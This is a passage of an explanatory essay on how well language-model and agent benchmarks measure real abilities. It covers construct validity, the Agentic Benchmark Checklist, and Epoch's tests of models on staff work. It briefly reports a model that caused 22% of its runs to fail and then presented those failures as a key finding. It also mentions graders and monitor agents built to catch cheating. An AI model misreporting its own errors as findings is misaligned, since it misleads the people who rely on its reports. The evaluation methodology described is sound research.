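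In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmarks for language models handle this. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each. The review covers articles up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that need audio or video.

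The reviewers split each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For OpenAGI, the phenomenon is the ability to plan with expert models, the task is to repair and interpret damaged data, and the metric is the similarity of the output to a stored answer. A benchmark can go wrong at any of the three, or when researchers draw conclusions from the result. These are some of the counts:

| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
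|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compare with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compare with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even among the articles with a definition, 47.8% defined something that researchers still dispute. The percentages are less precise than they look, because when two reviewers each read 46 of the articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, most articles clearly lacked a statistical test, since only 16% were found to have one and a missing test is fairly easy to notice.

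Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which include defining the phenomenon, measuring only that phenomenon, choosing representative tasks and analysing errors. They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and conclude that it is a generally valid test of school mathematics. It is less clear that its scores measure logical reasoning in general, which is how people sometimes use them. OpenAGI has a similar problem, but the gap between its tasks and the claims based on them is much wider.

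Construct validity has several parts, and OpenAGI does better on some than on others:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | OpenAGI |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks relevant at first sight | Good: most tasks need several tools |
| Content | The tasks cover all important aspects of the ability | Poor: no missing tools, unclear requests or failed calls |
| Ecological | The tasks resemble real use | Poor: uniform damage, named in the request |
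| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Some evidence |
| Discriminant | Scores don't simply follow tests of other abilities | Little evidence |
| Predictive | Scores forecast later performance | Little evidence |

The evidence of convergent validity comes from TaskBench. In 2023, GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 ranked in the same order on TaskBench's Hugging Face tools as on OpenAGI with examples. This is only mild support, because two random rankings of three models would agree one time in six. The match also doesn't show that either benchmark measures planning in particular. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three at most things, and a test of school mathematics might well have produced the same order. To show discriminant validity, researchers would need to test models that plan well but are weak at mathematics, or the reverse, and find that OpenAGI's scores track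 planning ability.

### Two conditions for an agent benchmark

Agents bring further problems, because they act on software and produce results that are hard to grade. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the agent gets a positive result if and only if it succeeded. Together they make a chain:

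has the ability ⇔ succeeds at the task ⇔ gets a positive result.

Each link can break in either direction, which gives four kinds of fault. The benchmarks described earlier supply an example of each:

| Fault | Condition it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the ability | Task validity | A lookup table can plan OpenAGI's tasks |
| Ability without success | Task validity | A GTA controller asks a sensible question and no user replies |
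| Success with a low score | Outcome validity | A working plan loses points on TaskBench for a harmless change of order |
| Failure with a high score | Outcome validity | OpenAGI's text metric gives most of the credit for "23" when the answer is "22" |

To turn the two conditions into practical advice, the researchers studied the faults of popular agent benchmarks and borrowed methods from fields such as software testing. They produced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has sections on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The reporting section covers weaknesses that a benchmark's builders can't fully remove but should at least disclose.

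*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to a benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine-learning methods. Each task starts from a human-verified copy of the original result. The agent has no access to the test data, and a separate agent calculates the score so that the first can't write its own grading code. Another agent inspects the record for attempts to cheat, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of people. They also report how much scores vary between runs. The main checklist item they could not satisfy was a comparison with human researchers.

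The checklist can make a score more trustworthy without broadening the ability it measures. If Ge and colleagues rewrote their requests, fixed their metrics and tested all 185 tasks, OpenAGI could become a sound test of planning with fourteen known expert models. But it would still provide little evidence about memory, learning or the use of unfamiliar tools.

### Whether scores predict real work

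Whether a benchmark score predicts performance on other tasks matters most to someone who wants to use an agent. For multimodal tool benchmarks, the evidence comes mostly from a few models that were tested on more than one. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.2 on both VTC-Bench and TOBench. But the small Qwen model trained with SPORT slightly outscored GPT-4o on GTA and fell well behind it on GAIA, probably because its training used GTA's toolkit. Scores may be better predictors for models that weren't trained for the test, but two pairs of models are too few to establish this.

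Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has better evidence on how general benchmarks relate to real work. It gave models tasks from its own staff's work. The October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic and drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that matched what Epoch expects of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

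Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but designed a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

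The tasks exclude some work that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The 65% therefore describes only the harder remainder of Epoch employees' work.

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, and in October the two models also did equally well on real tasks. But even the highest index scores don't mean that a model can do the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others, and none met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two that top the index.

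The tie between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's tasks is also less exact than it looks, because 11 tasks are very few. Suppose that the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to another. The average difference would then have a standard error of

25 / √11 ≈ 7.5 points,

so the two could easily tie even if one were really several points better at Epoch's work. Their results on other kinds of work could differ much more.

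Results also vary by field of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, whereas Epoch's tasks are those of a small research group. "Real work", like "tool use", is therefore not a single ability. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra also led Fable 5.1 on the overall index but scored lower on software engineering, with 164 against Fable's 167.

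Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Researchers often design benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. All three reasons apply to tool benchmarks. TAE-Bench, for example, grades results only with code. GPT-6 Astra solved 87% of its tasks and scored near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, but met only 65% of Epoch's requirements. The model can use tools well and learn unfamiliar environments quickly, but still misjudge which result of an experiment is worth reporting.

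Fable 5.1's cluttered chart suggests that an agent on a real task needs taste as well as a tool that displays the result. Looking at the chart again won't help a model that can't tell it is cluttered. Taste is another ability that output scores rarely isolate, and few of the benchmarks for chaining experts test for it.

### The evidence each claim needs

People make claims of very different sizes on the basis of tool-use scores. The larger ones need other kinds of evidence, not just higher scores on the same tasks:

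| Claim about a system | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| It chooses tools from a known list | Correct choices on many distinct requests that don't name the tools; credit for any plan that works; a score well above that of a lookup table |
| It copes with new tools | Success with tools that were absent from its training and have uninformative names; a count of the examples or trial runs it needed; refusal when no tool can do the job |
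| It completes real work | Finished results that an employer would accept from a person; tasks sampled from the whole job, including parts that are hard to grade; a comparison with people on the same tasks |
| It is generally capable | A profile across many separate abilities, including lasting memory; efficient learning on unfamiliar tasks; results with and without tools; no serious gap hidden by an average |
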